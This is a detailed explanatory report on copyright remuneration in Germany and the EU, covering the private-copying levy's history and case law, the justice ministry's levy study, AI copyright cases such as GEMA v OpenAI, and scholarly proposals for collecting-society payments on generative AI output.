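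GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, and GESAC, the association of European authors' societies, welcomed the EU ministers' call for a copyright bill as an "important signal" (Schlinger 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*). They were responding to the meeting of 20 November, where the ministers asked for fair payment in general. In February, GEMA had told the Bundestag's culture committee that a payment model must also include output and that societies could play "an important role" in it, as Cornelißen notes. GEMA would therefore probably welcome a payment that is triggered by output and collected by societies. It is less likely to welcome free release, because it has its own licensing business. Staats's paper suggests that VG Wort may hold a similar position, although he was not writing on its behalf. He too wants societies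 to collect a payment on output, but only after developers have paid for training.

Initiative Urheberrecht, the alliance of creators' organisations, asked for more control over training. Its statement to the same committee, *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), calls for an opt-in, payment and effective enforcement. With an opt-in, a developer would need permission before using a work. The German proposal would instead make it easier to object, so the work of a writer who overlooked or did not understand the form could still end up in a training dataset.

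Film authors have a particular reason to want both payments. German copyright law presumes that directors, editors and others who work on a film grant the producer extensive rights to use it. A producer could therefore license a film for AI training without the editor having a say, and the editor might get no share of the fee. In the BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie* (2026), film authors' associations ask for a direct claim to payment for AI uses alongside licensing. Under the German terms, film authors would have to choose between the two, or the producer could choose for them.

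Large publishers and record companies can manage without a society more easily because they have the files and the lawyers. They would compare the share they expected from a society with the price of a direct deal. If the law allowed a separate decision for each work, a publisher might license its bestsellers directly and release its older titles, for which no developer had made an offer.

The technology industry is the least likely to be persuaded. Nasscom dissented in India, and Swico (2025), the Swiss industry association, took a similar position. Swico sees no urgent need for new law because rights holders can already protect their content with paywalls and opt-outs, and it warns that a special national regime would put Swiss companies at a disadvantage. An EU-wide payment would partly meet that concern, since every provider selling in the EU would owe it. Paywalls do not address the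 argument behind the German proposal, because a composer who hides new songs from AI developers must still compete for commissions with generators already trained on other people's music.

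## How does Germany's private-copying levy work?

Makers, importers and sellers of copying devices and storage media pay Germany's private-copying levy to compensate for lawful private copies. The levy goes back to a dispute in the 1950s over tape recorders, an earlier technology that millions of people used to copy music in private, where composers could neither see them nor sell them a licence.

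### Tape recorders and identity cards

Germany's 1901 copyright act let people copy works for personal use. At the time, people mostly copied sheet music or poems by hand, which cost composers and poets little income. Then households began to buy tape recorders, and GEMA sued the manufacturer Grundig. In 1955 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) ruled that the old exception did not cover tape recordings. Anyone who taped a protected song from the radio now needed permission, but few people asked for it.

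GEMA did not know who owned a recorder, so it wanted sellers to check buyers' identity cards and pass on their names. The court refused in 1964. Even with a list of names, GEMA could have proved that someone had recorded music only by finding out what they did in their home, which the constitution protects. But the court suggested that GEMA might be able to claim payment from the manufacturers, who earned money from machines they knew people would use to record protected music.

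Legislators took up the idea a year later in the Copyright Act of 1965, which permitted private recordings and gave rights holders a claim to payment from the makers of recorders. The Act capped the payment at 5% of the manufacturer's revenue from selling the machines, according to a study for the Justice Ministry quoted in *BMJV-Forschungsvorhaben*, a paper by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. A share of revenue was easy to calculate, but it had little to do with how much people recorded.

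In 1985 the Bundestag extended the levy to blank tapes and photocopiers and wrote fixed amounts into an annex to the Act. The maker of a video recorder owed 18 marks (€9.21) per machine, and the maker of a blank audio cassette owed 12 pfennigs per hour of playing time. These amounts still applied in 2007, when people were copying music with CD burners, MP3 players and PCs. Only the legislature could change the amounts, and companies argued in court about whether the old categories covered the new machines.

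### Negotiated rates since 2008

A draft law by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2006), the federal justice ministry, was meant to end this dependence on the legislature. It tied the levy to how much people actually used each type of device for copying, and left the amount largely to the societies and the device industry. The government's bill, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed as *Drucksache 16/1828*, also offered the two sides voluntary conciliation and included a new cap of 5% of the sale price. The Bundestag replaced the cap with a vaguer rule on price, and the reform took effect on 1 January 2008.

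Section 54a of the Copyright Act now contains the criteria for setting the levy. The main one is how much people actually use a type of device for lawful private copying. Storage capacity, the ability to rewrite a medium, and copy protection, which blocks copying, also count. If people use several devices together, such as a PC and a printer, the combined levy must be reasonable. The levy must not unreasonably burden manufacturers and must be reasonable relative to the device's price.

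In theory, the two sides can work out a rate from these criteria. Suppose a survey finds that an average owner copies 100 songs during a phone's life, and a comparable licence costs 10 cents a song. The starting figure is €10, which is what the copies would have cost if people had bought licences for them. Lawyers call this method a licence analogy. The price rule would probably require a reduction for a phone that sells for €80, but not for one that sells for €800.

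Under the Collecting Societies Act, societies are expected to base their tariffs for devices on an empirical study already carried out in a procedure at the Arbitration Board. A negotiated framework agreement can replace such a tariff. Companies owe the levy even without either, because the claim follows directly from the Copyright Act.

### What happens when an importer sells a smartphone

A company importing 100,000 smartphones into Germany first has to know whether the levy applies to phones. Section 54 covers types of devices and storage media that people use for private copying, alone or with other devices or media, whether or not a particular buyer copies anything. A working group of the Verbraucherschutzministerkonferenz, the conference of the German states' consumer ministers, gives hard drives, printers, memory sticks and blank discs as examples.

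The technical ability to copy is not enough to make a device subject to the levy. In *Urheberrechtliche Vergütungspflicht für Smartwatches* (2025), the Munich Higher Regional Court (OLG München) looked at how people normally use the type of device and decided that smartwatches are subject to the levy, even though people use them with phones for which the levy has already been paid.

The importer is liable for the levy together with the manufacturer and, in principle, any dealer that resells the phones. The societies can therefore claim the levy from a company in Germany if the manufacturer is in South Korea. A dealer doesn't have to pay if its supplier is bound by a framework agreement, or if the dealer reports its stock and its suppliers twice a year. No levy is due on phones that the importer sells abroad, since people are unlikely to use them for copying in Germany.

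Section 54e requires the importer to report the type and number of devices every month. The societies can also demand information under section 54f, including the names of a dealer's suppliers. A company that gives incomplete or false information may have to pay twice the normal rate (gesetze.legal, *§ 54f UrhG*). Sellers must mention the levy on invoices to other businesses.

Section 54c also requires copy shops, libraries, schools and universities that run photocopiers to make a separate payment. The payment depends on how they use the machines, so section 54g lets the collecting societies inspect copy shops during business hours. These inspections are much less intrusive than the searches of private homes that GEMA would have needed in the 1960s.

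Under section 54h, only a collecting society can enforce these claims, as with library loans. But several societies represent the rights holders, so the importer could receive a separate demand from each.

Germany's collecting societies set up the ZPÜ (Zentralstelle für private Überspielungsrechte) in 1963. It is a partnership of nine societies, including GEMA, GVL, VG Wort, VG Bild-Kunst and several societies for film producers. GEMA manages the ZPÜ from Munich. For phones, PCs, tablets and storage media, the ZPÜ negotiates framework agreements, publishes tariffs, receives reports, sends bills and sues companies that do not pay. VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst handle printers, scanners and copiers, which people use mainly for texts and pictures.

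In December 2015 the societies and Bitkom reached a framework agreement on mobile phones. The standard rate for a phone sold to a consumer was €6.25, and companies that joined the agreement paid €5. Both rates were half as high for phones sold to businesses. If an importer concealed sales, the ZPÜ could demand up to twice the standard rate. The standard consumer rate adds about 1% to the price of a €600 phone if the importer passes it on in full. An agreement of January 2014 set the standard rate at €13.19 for a consumer PC and €4 for a business PC.

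The ZPÜ deducts its costs and divides the rest of the importer's money among its member societies according to the kinds of works people copy. GEMA and GVL share the money for music, for example, while VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst receive money for texts and pictures. Each society then deducts its own costs and pays out the rest under its distribution plan. The publishers' share under these plans is disputed separately.

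The levy brought in half of VG Wort's income in 2025, but at most about 4% of GEMA's. Across the EU, levies raise more than a billion euros a year, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2024), the European technology industry's association.

Levy income has not kept growing with the number of devices. After inflation, worldwide revenue in 2023 and 2024 was about the same as from 2007 to 2010, according to the *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. Revenue peaked in 2016 because of settlements, probably including the German agreement on phones, which brought in money for several past years at once. Collecting societies' accounts can therefore be misleading about the levy in a single year.

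### Payment for harm

The German rules must comply with Directive 2001/29, which lets EU countries permit private copying if rights holders receive fair compensation. The directive leaves open who must pay and how much, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has settled much of the detail.

The leading case is Padawan v SGAE, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2010. The Spanish collecting society SGAE had demanded €16,759 from Padawan, a Spanish company that sold blank discs and MP3 players, for two years of sales. The court held that fair compensation must be based on the harm that private copying causes to rights holders. In principle, the people who make the copies should pay this compensation. Because billing them individually would be impractical, a country may charge the companies that supply the devices, which can add the charge to their prices.

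Padawan had also sold to businesses. If a private person buys a blank disc, a society may assume, without proving it, that the buyer will use it for copying. That assumption makes no sense for a hospital that buys discs to store X-rays, and the court ruled that a country must not charge the levy indiscriminately on media clearly meant for other uses. Germany's lower rates for business phones and PCs reflect this difference, on the assumption that employees make some private copies at work.

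A company that sells millions of discs through shops cannot always know who the final buyers are. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana*, decided in 2013, the court therefore allowed Austria to charge the levy on all recording media at first, provided that real practical difficulties justified doing so and that those who should not have paid had an effective right to a refund that was not excessively difficult to use. A hospital that had to fill in ten pages to recover €3 would not have an effective right to a refund.

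Amazon also had to pay in the country where its customers lived, even if someone had already paid a levy in another EU country. It would have to seek a refund there. This avoids a gap in payments to rights holders, but the seller has to finance both payments until an authority or society refunds one. An earlier case concerned Opus, a German online shop that sold blank media to Dutch customers. Its terms treated the customers as importers, who would have owed the Dutch levy. In 2011 the court held that the Netherlands had to ensure rights holders were actually paid, if necessary by charging the foreign shop.

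The payment does not have to go entirely to individual rights holders. The Amazon ruling allowed Austria to spend half of its levy income on social and cultural institutions, provided that these benefited rights holders and did not discriminate. According to CISAC, more than twenty countries reserve part of the money for such purposes by law.

Paying the compensation from taxes is harder. Spain replaced its levy with a payment from the state budget, but the Court of Justice rejected that scheme in 2016 because it did not ensure that the people who make private copies bear the cost. Taxes also come from companies, which cannot rely on the private-copying exception. Some Nordic countries have nevertheless moved to compensation from public funds, so the design of such a system matters.

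### The gap for cloud storage

People who used to copy music onto external hard drives may now upload it to cloud storage. Austro-Mechana, the Austrian society for mechanical music rights, demanded a levy from Strato, a German company that offered cloud storage to customers in Austria. The EU Court of Justice decided in 2022 that such an upload can be a private copy and that rights holders must receive fair compensation for it, but it did not require Austria to charge Strato. A country may instead collect the money from others, such as the makers of the phones and PCs used for the upload, as long as the total covers the harm to rights holders.

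In Germany, nobody has paid for cloud copies so far, according to *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zur Studie des BMJV* (2026), a paper by the Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella organisation of German cultural associations. The companies that owe the device levy refuse to pay for them. The Netherlands charges for cloud copies through a surcharge on devices.

Rights holders have also failed to get money from cloud providers under the existing law. In a 2024 Munich case, the claimant argued that courts should apply the rules for device makers to cloud services by analogy, because EU law required compensation. The Deutscher Kulturrat reports that in 2025 the BGH found that section 54c, which covers payment by operators of copying machines, does not cover cloud services in its present form either. A court could not rewrite that section, which refers to photocopies, so it is up to the legislature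 to specify who must pay.

Another open dispute is whether songs and films downloaded from a streaming service for offline use are private copies that require a levy, or part of a service for which rights holders have already sold a licence. A Spotify customer, for instance, can play downloaded songs on a plane but loses access to them when the subscription ends. A case between the Dutch levy organisation and HP was still pending at the Court of Justice in March 2026. According to IE-Forum's *Thuiskopieheffing is nog niet op haar retour*, a Dutch article on levies and streaming, the Advocate General's opinion had made an extension of the levy less likely.

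### Long disputes and late bills

The justice ministry hoped in 2006 that negotiated rates would adapt to new technology, but the parties often argued for years about devices that buyers had already thrown away.

In March 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) was still deciding whether companies owed a levy on PCs under the law that applied until the end of 2007 (Omnilex, 2017). The PCs in question were at least nine years old by then. One argument in the case was that manufacturers could foresee people recording television on PCs, because magazines and manuals had explained how to do it.

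Disputes under the newer law were not settled much faster. The January 2014 agreement on PCs applied to machines sold since the start of 2011, and the December 2015 agreement on phones reached back to January 2008. Companies outside such agreements could keep disputing their bills. One of them told the ZPÜ in May 2017 how many PCs it had put on the market, and the two were still in court in 2024.

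Collecting societies may claim payment for past sales even if they had not set a tariff at the time, as the BGH confirmed in December 2017 in *Vergütungspflicht für Geräte und Speichermedien zur Vervielfältigung* (2017). The court's decision on external hard drives, *externe Festplatten* (2017), makes clear that both the duty to pay and the amount follow from the Copyright Act. A tariff only puts a figure on an existing debt. Manufacturers and importers generally cannot object that they did not know about the debt.

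This protects authors from companies that delay negotiations in the hope of paying less, but it is hard on small importers. They have to guess the levy when they set their prices, and if they guess too low, they cannot ask their customers for another €5 several years later. Meanwhile, competitors that never report their sales can undercut them. Bitkom says that cheap USB sticks and memory cards often reach German buyers directly from outside the EU, without anyone managing to collect a levy from the seller.

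One reason for the delays is that the Arbitration Board is overloaded. In September 2017 it decided a case with a 2012 file number, and either side could still go to court. The Collecting Societies Act of 2016 was supposed to speed up the process. The official review of the Act is now examining whether it did, according to Bitkom's *Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026).

The levy also creates administrative work for companies that pay without a dispute. Bitkom cites a 2022 Austrian study by the research institute Economica, which estimated that companies spent 13 minutes and about €11 on each levy transaction, while the levy on a mobile phone was €2.50. One transaction can cover many phones, so the administrative cost per phone may be much lower than €11. Economica put the companies' extra costs at €1.9 million to €3.7 million a year. Germany has about nine times Austria's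 population, so similar costs per head would be €17 million to €33 million a year. This is a rough guess, because Germany charges the levy on more types of devices and has different procedures.

The levy costs consumers little. CISAC estimates it at €3.19 per person in a household of four with many devices, and €1.14 per person for an elderly couple with few. CISAC represents the societies that receive the money, but even several times these amounts would not be a major household expense. A stronger objection is that someone who buys a large memory card for holiday photos pays for private copies they will never make.

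### Why the levy differs from country to country

Buyers in 22 EU countries may have to pay a levy on phones, laptops, printers or games consoles, but the devices and rates vary by country. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE argues in *The 60-year Copyright Levies saga* (2024) that these differences distort prices and discourage trade between countries. A dealer that sells the same tablet in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands has to look up three rates and report to three organisations.

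The requirement to compensate harm does not lead to a common price, because countries measure the harm differently. Under Austrian law, as reproduced by JUSLINE, those who set the rates are to consider the harm to authors, existing rates at home and comparable rates in other EU countries. They are also to avoid disproportionate changes, which makes the levy more predictable but can preserve an old rate after people have changed their habits. In the Netherlands, Dialogic's *Reassessment of home copying rates* (2025) examined the damage per copy for a review of the rates.

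Streaming makes the differences harder to justify. In Finland, private copies fell from 725 million in 2013 to 194 million in 2025, according to a government survey that Bitkom cites. If German habits have changed in the same way, the harm from private copying should have fallen in Germany too, though uploads to the cloud could offset part of the decline. Yet France is renegotiating its rates and plans to include PCs, while Italy and Sweden have drafts for higher rates. Bitkom takes these plans as proof that the levy no longer reflects how much people copy. Collecting societies see them as a late adjustment for devices and services that the old rates left out.

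### What did the Justice Ministry's study recommend?

The ministry commissioned a study to give the German debate a firmer basis. *Angemessene Vergütung insbesondere im Bereich Streaming und Plattform-Ökonomie* (Handke, Kraetzig, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) is nearly 700 pages long and covers creators' pay on streaming services and platforms, as well as payment for uses that the law permits. DIW Econ, a Berlin economic consultancy, published it. The study's team of lawyers and economists included Senftleben, who later proposed the basic payment for AI output. The ministry released the study on 12 September 2025 and asked for comments, according to the *Stellungnahme* (reply) from game, the German games industry's association.

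The team analysed the German levy law and compared it with the systems in nine other EU countries, Norway and Switzerland, using regulations, collecting organisations' annual reports and expert interviews. According to IE-Forum's summary of the main result, levy income in many countries has stayed fairly stable despite streaming, often because those countries extended the levy to new devices as old ones disappeared. In Belgium, however, levy income has fallen for almost ten years. The Belgian levy organisation attributes this to the late inclusion of computers and other devices, and to cloud copies that the Belgian levy does not cover.

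The team's finding shows that levies can keep bringing in money after the technology legislators introduced them for is gone. But as Bitkom points out, stable income does not show that people still copy as much as before, because a country can make up for fewer copies by charging for more devices.

The study sharply criticised the German reform of 2008, concluding that the licence analogy has "practically failed", according to a passage that Bitkom quotes. Sometimes there were no reliable data on how people used a device. Even where data showed how much people copied, there was often no comparable licence to show what a copy was worth, such as one for the owner's second phone. The parties or the Arbitration Board then simply had to decide on a price.

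The parties also have not agreed on what a survey should count. According to the study, it is unclear for most of the digital uses that matter today whether they are private copies that require payment, and the parties cannot resolve this uncertainty themselves. For example, if the ZPÜ counts songs that subscribers download from a streaming service and Bitkom does not, both can survey the same phone owners and reach very different rates.

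According to the study, they instead negotiate mostly about the price of the device. Section 54a's rule that the levy must be reasonable in relation to the price was meant to correct unusually high results, but it has become the main yardstick. The study therefore considered a fixed upper limit, such as 5% of the price, which would bring back part of the 1965 system. A 5% limit would be €30 for a €600 phone, far above the €6.25 agreed in 2015, but only €1 for a €20 memory card.

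The study preferred to repair the existing levy rather than replace the system completely. The alternatives it considered were payment from taxes, a "culture contribution" and a model in which publishers and producers would pay authors for permitted uses. It also rejected a claim against the people who make the copies, because enforcing it would be prohibitively expensive. GEMA had run into the same problem with its identity cards in the 1960s.

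Its smaller proposals included a payment for cloud copies, an extension of the photocopier payment to digital storage, and a model case procedure to settle disputed legal questions for many companies at once. The model case procedure could save time if everyone waits for a single ruling on, say, downloads from streaming services. But Bitkom points out that new uses may appear before such a case is over.

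### How did creators and the industry respond?

The cultural associations supported the decision to keep the levy but were unhappy with much of the rest. In its press release *Studie für das Bundesjustizministerium enttäuscht* ("Study for the Federal Ministry of Justice disappoints", 2026), the Deutscher Kulturrat criticised the study for, among other things, not examining music and not disclosing which interested parties had taken part.

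It proposes a new claim, modelled on the operator payment, that would make cloud providers themselves pay. It also supports extending the existing operator payment to digital copies. A university library that makes this payment for its photocopiers could then also owe it for scanners that save articles to a memory stick.

The Kulturrat is more sceptical about a fixed percentage of the device price. It sees no reason why a song copied onto a cheap phone should be worth less than the same song on an expensive one. It says that authors regularly get less under the present rule than the measured use would justify, and that a 5% limit would only make the reduction more exact. The limit would not end disputes about surveys either, because the parties would still have to work out the amount below it.

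Its opponents at Bitkom say the societies' method regularly produces amounts above what the price rule allows, so a limit meant for exceptional cases decides the outcome. They cite the Arbitration Board's 2017 decision, which required a calculation that normally stays below the limit. Bitkom concludes that the societies overestimate the harm, while the Kulturrat concludes from the same pattern that the limit is too strict. Both could be partly right, since nobody has found an accepted price for a private copy.

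Bitkom also objects that the study relies on the ZPÜ's own surveys without a check of their methods. It asks, for example, whether people accurately remember how much they copied, and whether the surveys separate lawful from unlawful sources. These are reasonable questions, although Bitkom's members would save money if the answers led to a lower rate. An independent survey would help, but it could not settle the legal question of which copies count.

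The two sides differ most on what should happen next. Bitkom opposes any expansion and wants an independent investigation of funding from taxes or a culture contribution. The Deutscher Kulturrat wants to make the current system more dependable. It suggests that when someone terminates a framework agreement, the last agreed rates could continue to apply until the parties or a court set new ones. The ZPÜ would then keep receiving money during a dispute, and companies would know how much to include in their prices. To shorten disputes, the Kulturrat proposes a second chamber at the Arbitration Board, which existing law permits.

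Film authors and photographers also want to keep the levy. UrheberAllianz (2026), an alliance of directors, cinematographers, editors and designers, supports the Kulturrat's demand for a payment on cloud storage. In its longer reply, the UrheberAllianz agrees with the study that the levy is an established and secure way to compensate authors. FREELENS, a photographers' association, welcomes the study's caution about changing the system but objects to its treatment of AI training as text and data mining. It argues that photographers who do not want AI companies to use their pictures do not want compensation for that use either.

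## What legal claim could societies enforce against AI providers?

A collecting society can collect money only if the law obliges someone to pay. Clubs owe GEMA money because they play songs whose rights GEMA manages. But a new love song from Suno may sound like eighties synth pop without containing a melody or line of text from any earlier song. Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something, but not ideas, concepts or styles, so under present law nobody owns the style this song uses.

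That freedom is deliberate. In *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, Josef Drexl (2025) of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich describes copyright as a system that excludes competition by imitation to encourage competition between different works. A songwriter may not sell copies of "Forever Young" but may write another wistful synth ballad and compete for the same listeners. Drexl fears that generative AI will drive human works out of the market without copying them. Anyone who wants to charge for such output has to explain why an AI company should pay for what a human songwriter may do for free.

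### What have the courts decided?

Societies already have a claim when the output contains a protected text. On 11 November 2025, in GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich regional court upheld GEMA's claim over nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA had typed simple requests into ChatGPT, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and received the lyrics verbatim or slightly altered (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

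The court reasoned that a model must contain a text if it can reproduce it in answer to a simple request. It treated this, known as memorisation, as copying. GEMA did not need to know what was in the training data, because comparing the original with the output was enough (headnotes to LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The court accepted that the text-and-data-mining exception covers assembling a training dataset, but not the copies that end up inside the model. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output, though that could change if the user deliberately provoked it.

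OpenAI has to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how much it used them and what it earned, and pay damages. Its appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). Even if GEMA wins again, the court's reasoning will not apply to the love song, because there is no original to compare it with.

*Like Company v Google* was the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2023, a Hungarian news site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, and the answer mentioned a 25-metre pool and worried critics, neither of which was in the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the site's owner, Like Company, sued under the press publishers' right and does not claim copyright in its articles.

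In an opinion given on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, said that chatbots may repeat facts from the news. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), whether an answer infringes the publisher's right depends on whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's wording or form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably does not infringe the right, as Rijo notes.

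Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He nevertheless answers that, as a rule, the exception permits training. The Munich judges read it more narrowly. His opinion does not bind the Court, which began its deliberations in November. If the Court follows his main advice, it will not rule on training, and the Munich appeal court will have to interpret the exception itself or refer its own question to the Court.

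Neither the Munich judgment nor the opinion gives a society a claim for output in which no work is recognisable. Szpunar (2026) writes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. Legislators would need to create something new for the rest.

### A right that comes with its own exception

Some scholars believe that such output is already a use of the works behind it. Karl Riesenhuber, for example, calls it a "collective reproduction" of them. Staats finds that view well argued but legally uncertain, and wants legislators to settle the question by creating a new exclusive right. An author whose work helped produce an AI system's output could then allow or forbid the use of that output, even if no part of the work was recognisable in it.

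On its own, the right would be unworkable, because every photographer with work in a training dataset could veto every generated picture. The same law would therefore permit the use of output if the output was sufficiently different from any particular work and the developer had licensed its training material. In return, authors would receive a statutory remuneration claim that only a collecting society could enforce.

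Staats's approach of creating a right and then taking most of it away fits the new payment into a pattern that courts and collecting societies know. German remuneration claims usually compensate authors for a use that the law has removed from their control, such as a library loan. If authors have no right in the output to begin with, they have lost nothing that a payment could replace. Staats adds that legislators might also define the new right more narrowly from the start.

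The proposed claim rests on a policy judgment, which it cannot prove, that people whose works trained a system should share in what others earn with its output. Many readers will find that fair, but a film student also learns from the films she watches and owes their directors nothing when her own film makes money. The reason for treating AI differently has to be its scale, or the fact that developers, unlike the student, make copies.

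The licence condition causes a practical problem. If a developer trained a system without permission, using its output is unlawful, so there is no permitted use for which a society could demand payment. An advertising agency would be unlikely to avoid payment by arguing this, since it would be admitting an infringement. But the society would have to sue instead of sending an invoice, and it would be dealing with the companies least willing to pay.

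Senftleben sees another risk in removing AI training from the mining exception. The exception is the only place where EU legislators expressly confirm that using works purely as data requires permission. Without it, a court might decide that machine analysis falls outside copyright, and developers would owe nothing. Staats has no doubt that training involves copying that copyright law covers. If legislators agree, they could avoid the risk by stating expressly that training requires a licence.

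### Three reasons to charge for style

Senftleben offers three possible legal bases for a payment on output that takes only ideas and styles.

The oldest option is the *domaine public payant*, a payment for using material that belongs to everyone. AI systems distil styles and ideas from the whole stock of human works. Living authors and performers maintain and develop this stock, so as a community they may ask for payment when a company exploits it, whether or not any borrowed element is protected.

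This basis is hard to evade, because even a company that trained a model only on books from before 1900 would have to pay. The same basis could justify supporting a young composer who has not released anything. But if the claim belongs to a community, it is less clear why one novelist should receive €300 and another €30, or why the heirs of a songwriter who died in 2010 should get anything, though her songs are still in copyright and probably in the training data. Human artists also draw on the same stock for free, so legislators would need a reason to charge only companies that use machines.

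The second basis, which is closer to the technology, is the use of the numerical values that training leaves in a model. These values represent in abstract form what the model has extracted from human works. In Senftleben's view, they are hardly infringing copies unless the model has memorised a text, and he cites the English High Court's 2025 judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But every prompt activates them again. Legislators could give authors and performers a right to be paid for this activation, but not to forbid it.

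Because each prompt would trigger the payment, providers could not avoid it by training abroad. The payment is also tied more closely to human works than under the first basis. The company that trained its model on books from before 1900 would have a good argument that it owed nothing, because the model contains no traces of protected works.

Activation is too broad a test for when providers must pay, because a chatbot draws on parameter values it acquired from novels and newspaper articles even when a user asks it to sort a list of invoices. Senftleben's test is whether the output would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. That excludes the sorted invoices, but the test comes from copyright's definition of a work, not from activation. The right in training traces would therefore justify payment, but a separate rule would be needed to determine which outputs require it.

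His third basis comes from the three-step test in international and EU copyright law. An exception to copyright may apply only in certain special cases. It must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and it must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. The mining exception has to pass this test. Senftleben argues as follows:

1. The harm that counts includes more than lost licence fees for training. It also includes the customers whom authors later lose to generated content, which American lawyers call market dilution.
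2. This harm does not conflict with normal exploitation, because no author could ever sell licences for a style.
3. It may still prejudice authors unreasonably.
4. A fair payment can reduce the prejudice to a reasonable level.

The fourth step dates back to at least 1967, when delegates at the conference that revised the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, accepted that payment could make an exception tolerable. In 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the idea to a service that sent out copies from library collections. The court allowed the service but required payment, although no statute required it. Senftleben therefore thinks that courts could develop a payment for AI output without waiting for legislators.

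The claim to payment depends largely on which step of the three-step test the harm falls under. Payment can remedy a problem at the third step, but not a conflict with normal exploitation at the second. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an analysis of the Like Company case, places AI output that substitutes for original works at the second step. If that is right, the exception may not cover the training, and authors would get a right to refuse instead of a payment. Senftleben (2025) rejects this use of the market dilution argument, which a US court discussed in *Kadrey v Meta*, in *Das outputbasierte KI-Grundeinkommen*, the slides for a talk in Munich.

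Szpunar, by contrast, concludes in his opinion that the exception passes all three steps as it stands and causes no unreasonable prejudice. If the Court agreed, legislators could still introduce a payment, but they could no longer argue that the test required one, and national judges would have little reason to create one.

The test also sets limits only on exceptions to European copyright. A company that trained its model in the United States may never have needed the European exception, so it would be difficult to justify charging it a payment meant to make that exception acceptable. Senftleben's other two bases avoid this problem. Of the three bases, the right in training traces seems the most promising, because it connects the payment to human works and to something that happens when a European user types a prompt.

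### A share without a use

Drexl doubts that any of the usual tools will work. He sets six requirements for a fair payment:

- It should cover every use of AI, whether or not the output copies a work.
- The law of the country where the company offers its service should apply.
- AI developers should get easier access to works.
- The money should benefit authors and not the "copyright industry".
- The payment should fit copyright law.
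- It should also fit the law on collecting societies, which at present ties payouts to rights holders and to the use of their works.

Extended collective licences fail the second and fourth requirements, because they pay whoever holds the rights and do not cover training abroad. An exception for AI training combined with a payment would help authors, but it would not cover training abroad either. Legislators could instead tie the payment to the distribution of an AI system in Germany. German law would then apply, but the payment would no longer correspond to the copying that the exception allows, because the copying for training took place elsewhere under other rules.

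Drexl's solution is to drop the link to any use. Authors would have an independent claim to share in the revenue of commercial providers and deployers. The claim would arise when these companies made AI output possible in Germany, whether or not a particular author's work had trained the system. Drexl calls this benefit sharing and would combine it with a copyright exception allowing developers to train, at least where the output copies nothing.

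Drexl points to precedents in Directive 2019/790, under which journalists receive a share of the income from the press publishers' right and publishers may receive a share of authors' remuneration claims. Both rules divide money that someone pays for using a publication or a work, as when a platform uses a journalist's article. Drexl's claim would not require any such use, so the precedents support the idea of sharing better than they support a claim against companies that have used nothing protected in Germany.

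Staats's plan would fail the third requirement because developers would have to buy licences for all training. Senftleben's version with free training meets it, though publishers would receive money as well as authors. The reported German terms would give developers better access than Staats's plan, but a composer who objects could still keep her songs out of training.

### How similar is the private-copying levy?

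Supporters of an output payment often compare it with the levy on phones and PCs, which also raises money without anyone tracing particular songs.

| | Private-copying levy | Output remuneration |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Makers, importers and sellers of devices | Provider or deployer, depending on the plan |
| Trigger | Sale of a type of device that people use for copying | Generation or commercial use of AI output |
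| Harm | Private copies of protected works that people make without a licence | Loss of customers to generated content, and in some plans unpaid training |
| Proof for a single work | None | None |

Staats borrows the condition for payment from the levy. Just as the levy covers phones whatever a particular buyer does with them, his payment would be due if developers can be expected to train on works of a certain type, such as novels or photographs. Such works would only need to be generally suitable for training, so a novelist would not have to show that her book was in the dataset.

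This assumption is safer than the one about phones, because many phone owners never copy a song, while a company could hardly build a chatbot without large numbers of texts. But it establishes only that novels went into the training, not that a generated story uses them. The levy doesn't raise this second question, because a private copy of a song reproduces the song itself. Staats needs his new exclusive right to fill this gap. The comparison with phones would support a payment for training more directly than one for output.

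The harm also differs from that of private copying, because a generated song that replaces a composer's commission leaves no private copy for a survey to count. Legislators would have to compensate for lost trade, which copyright law normally leaves to competition. The EU rule requiring fair compensation for private copying does not support such a claim either, because it applies where authors have lost a right to forbid copying, and they have never had a right to forbid a similar style.

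Under Staats's plan, a hospital that used AI to write its brochures would owe money, but a private user would not. The levy works the other way, since it is meant for private users and should spare the hospital. The reported German terms are closer to it because the provider would pay in both cases, much as a phone maker does under the levy.

### Claims against upload platforms

A more recent model in German law is the UrhDaG, the Act on the copyright liability of platforms such as YouTube. Since 2021, it has required platforms to pay authors through collecting societies. Suppose an illustrator has granted a publisher the online rights in a cartoon, and a platform buys a licence from the publisher. Under section 4, the illustrator still has a direct claim to payment from the platform. Under section 5, users may upload parodies, caricatures and pastiches without permission, and the platform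 owes the original authors a fair payment. Authors cannot waive these claims, and only a collecting society can enforce them.

Senftleben compares his mandatory claim to rights like the illustrator's, which bypass the publisher. The payment for parodies is closer to the AI problem because it covers new content that borrows from old. But a generated ballad, unlike a parody, may not refer to a particular song that listeners can name.

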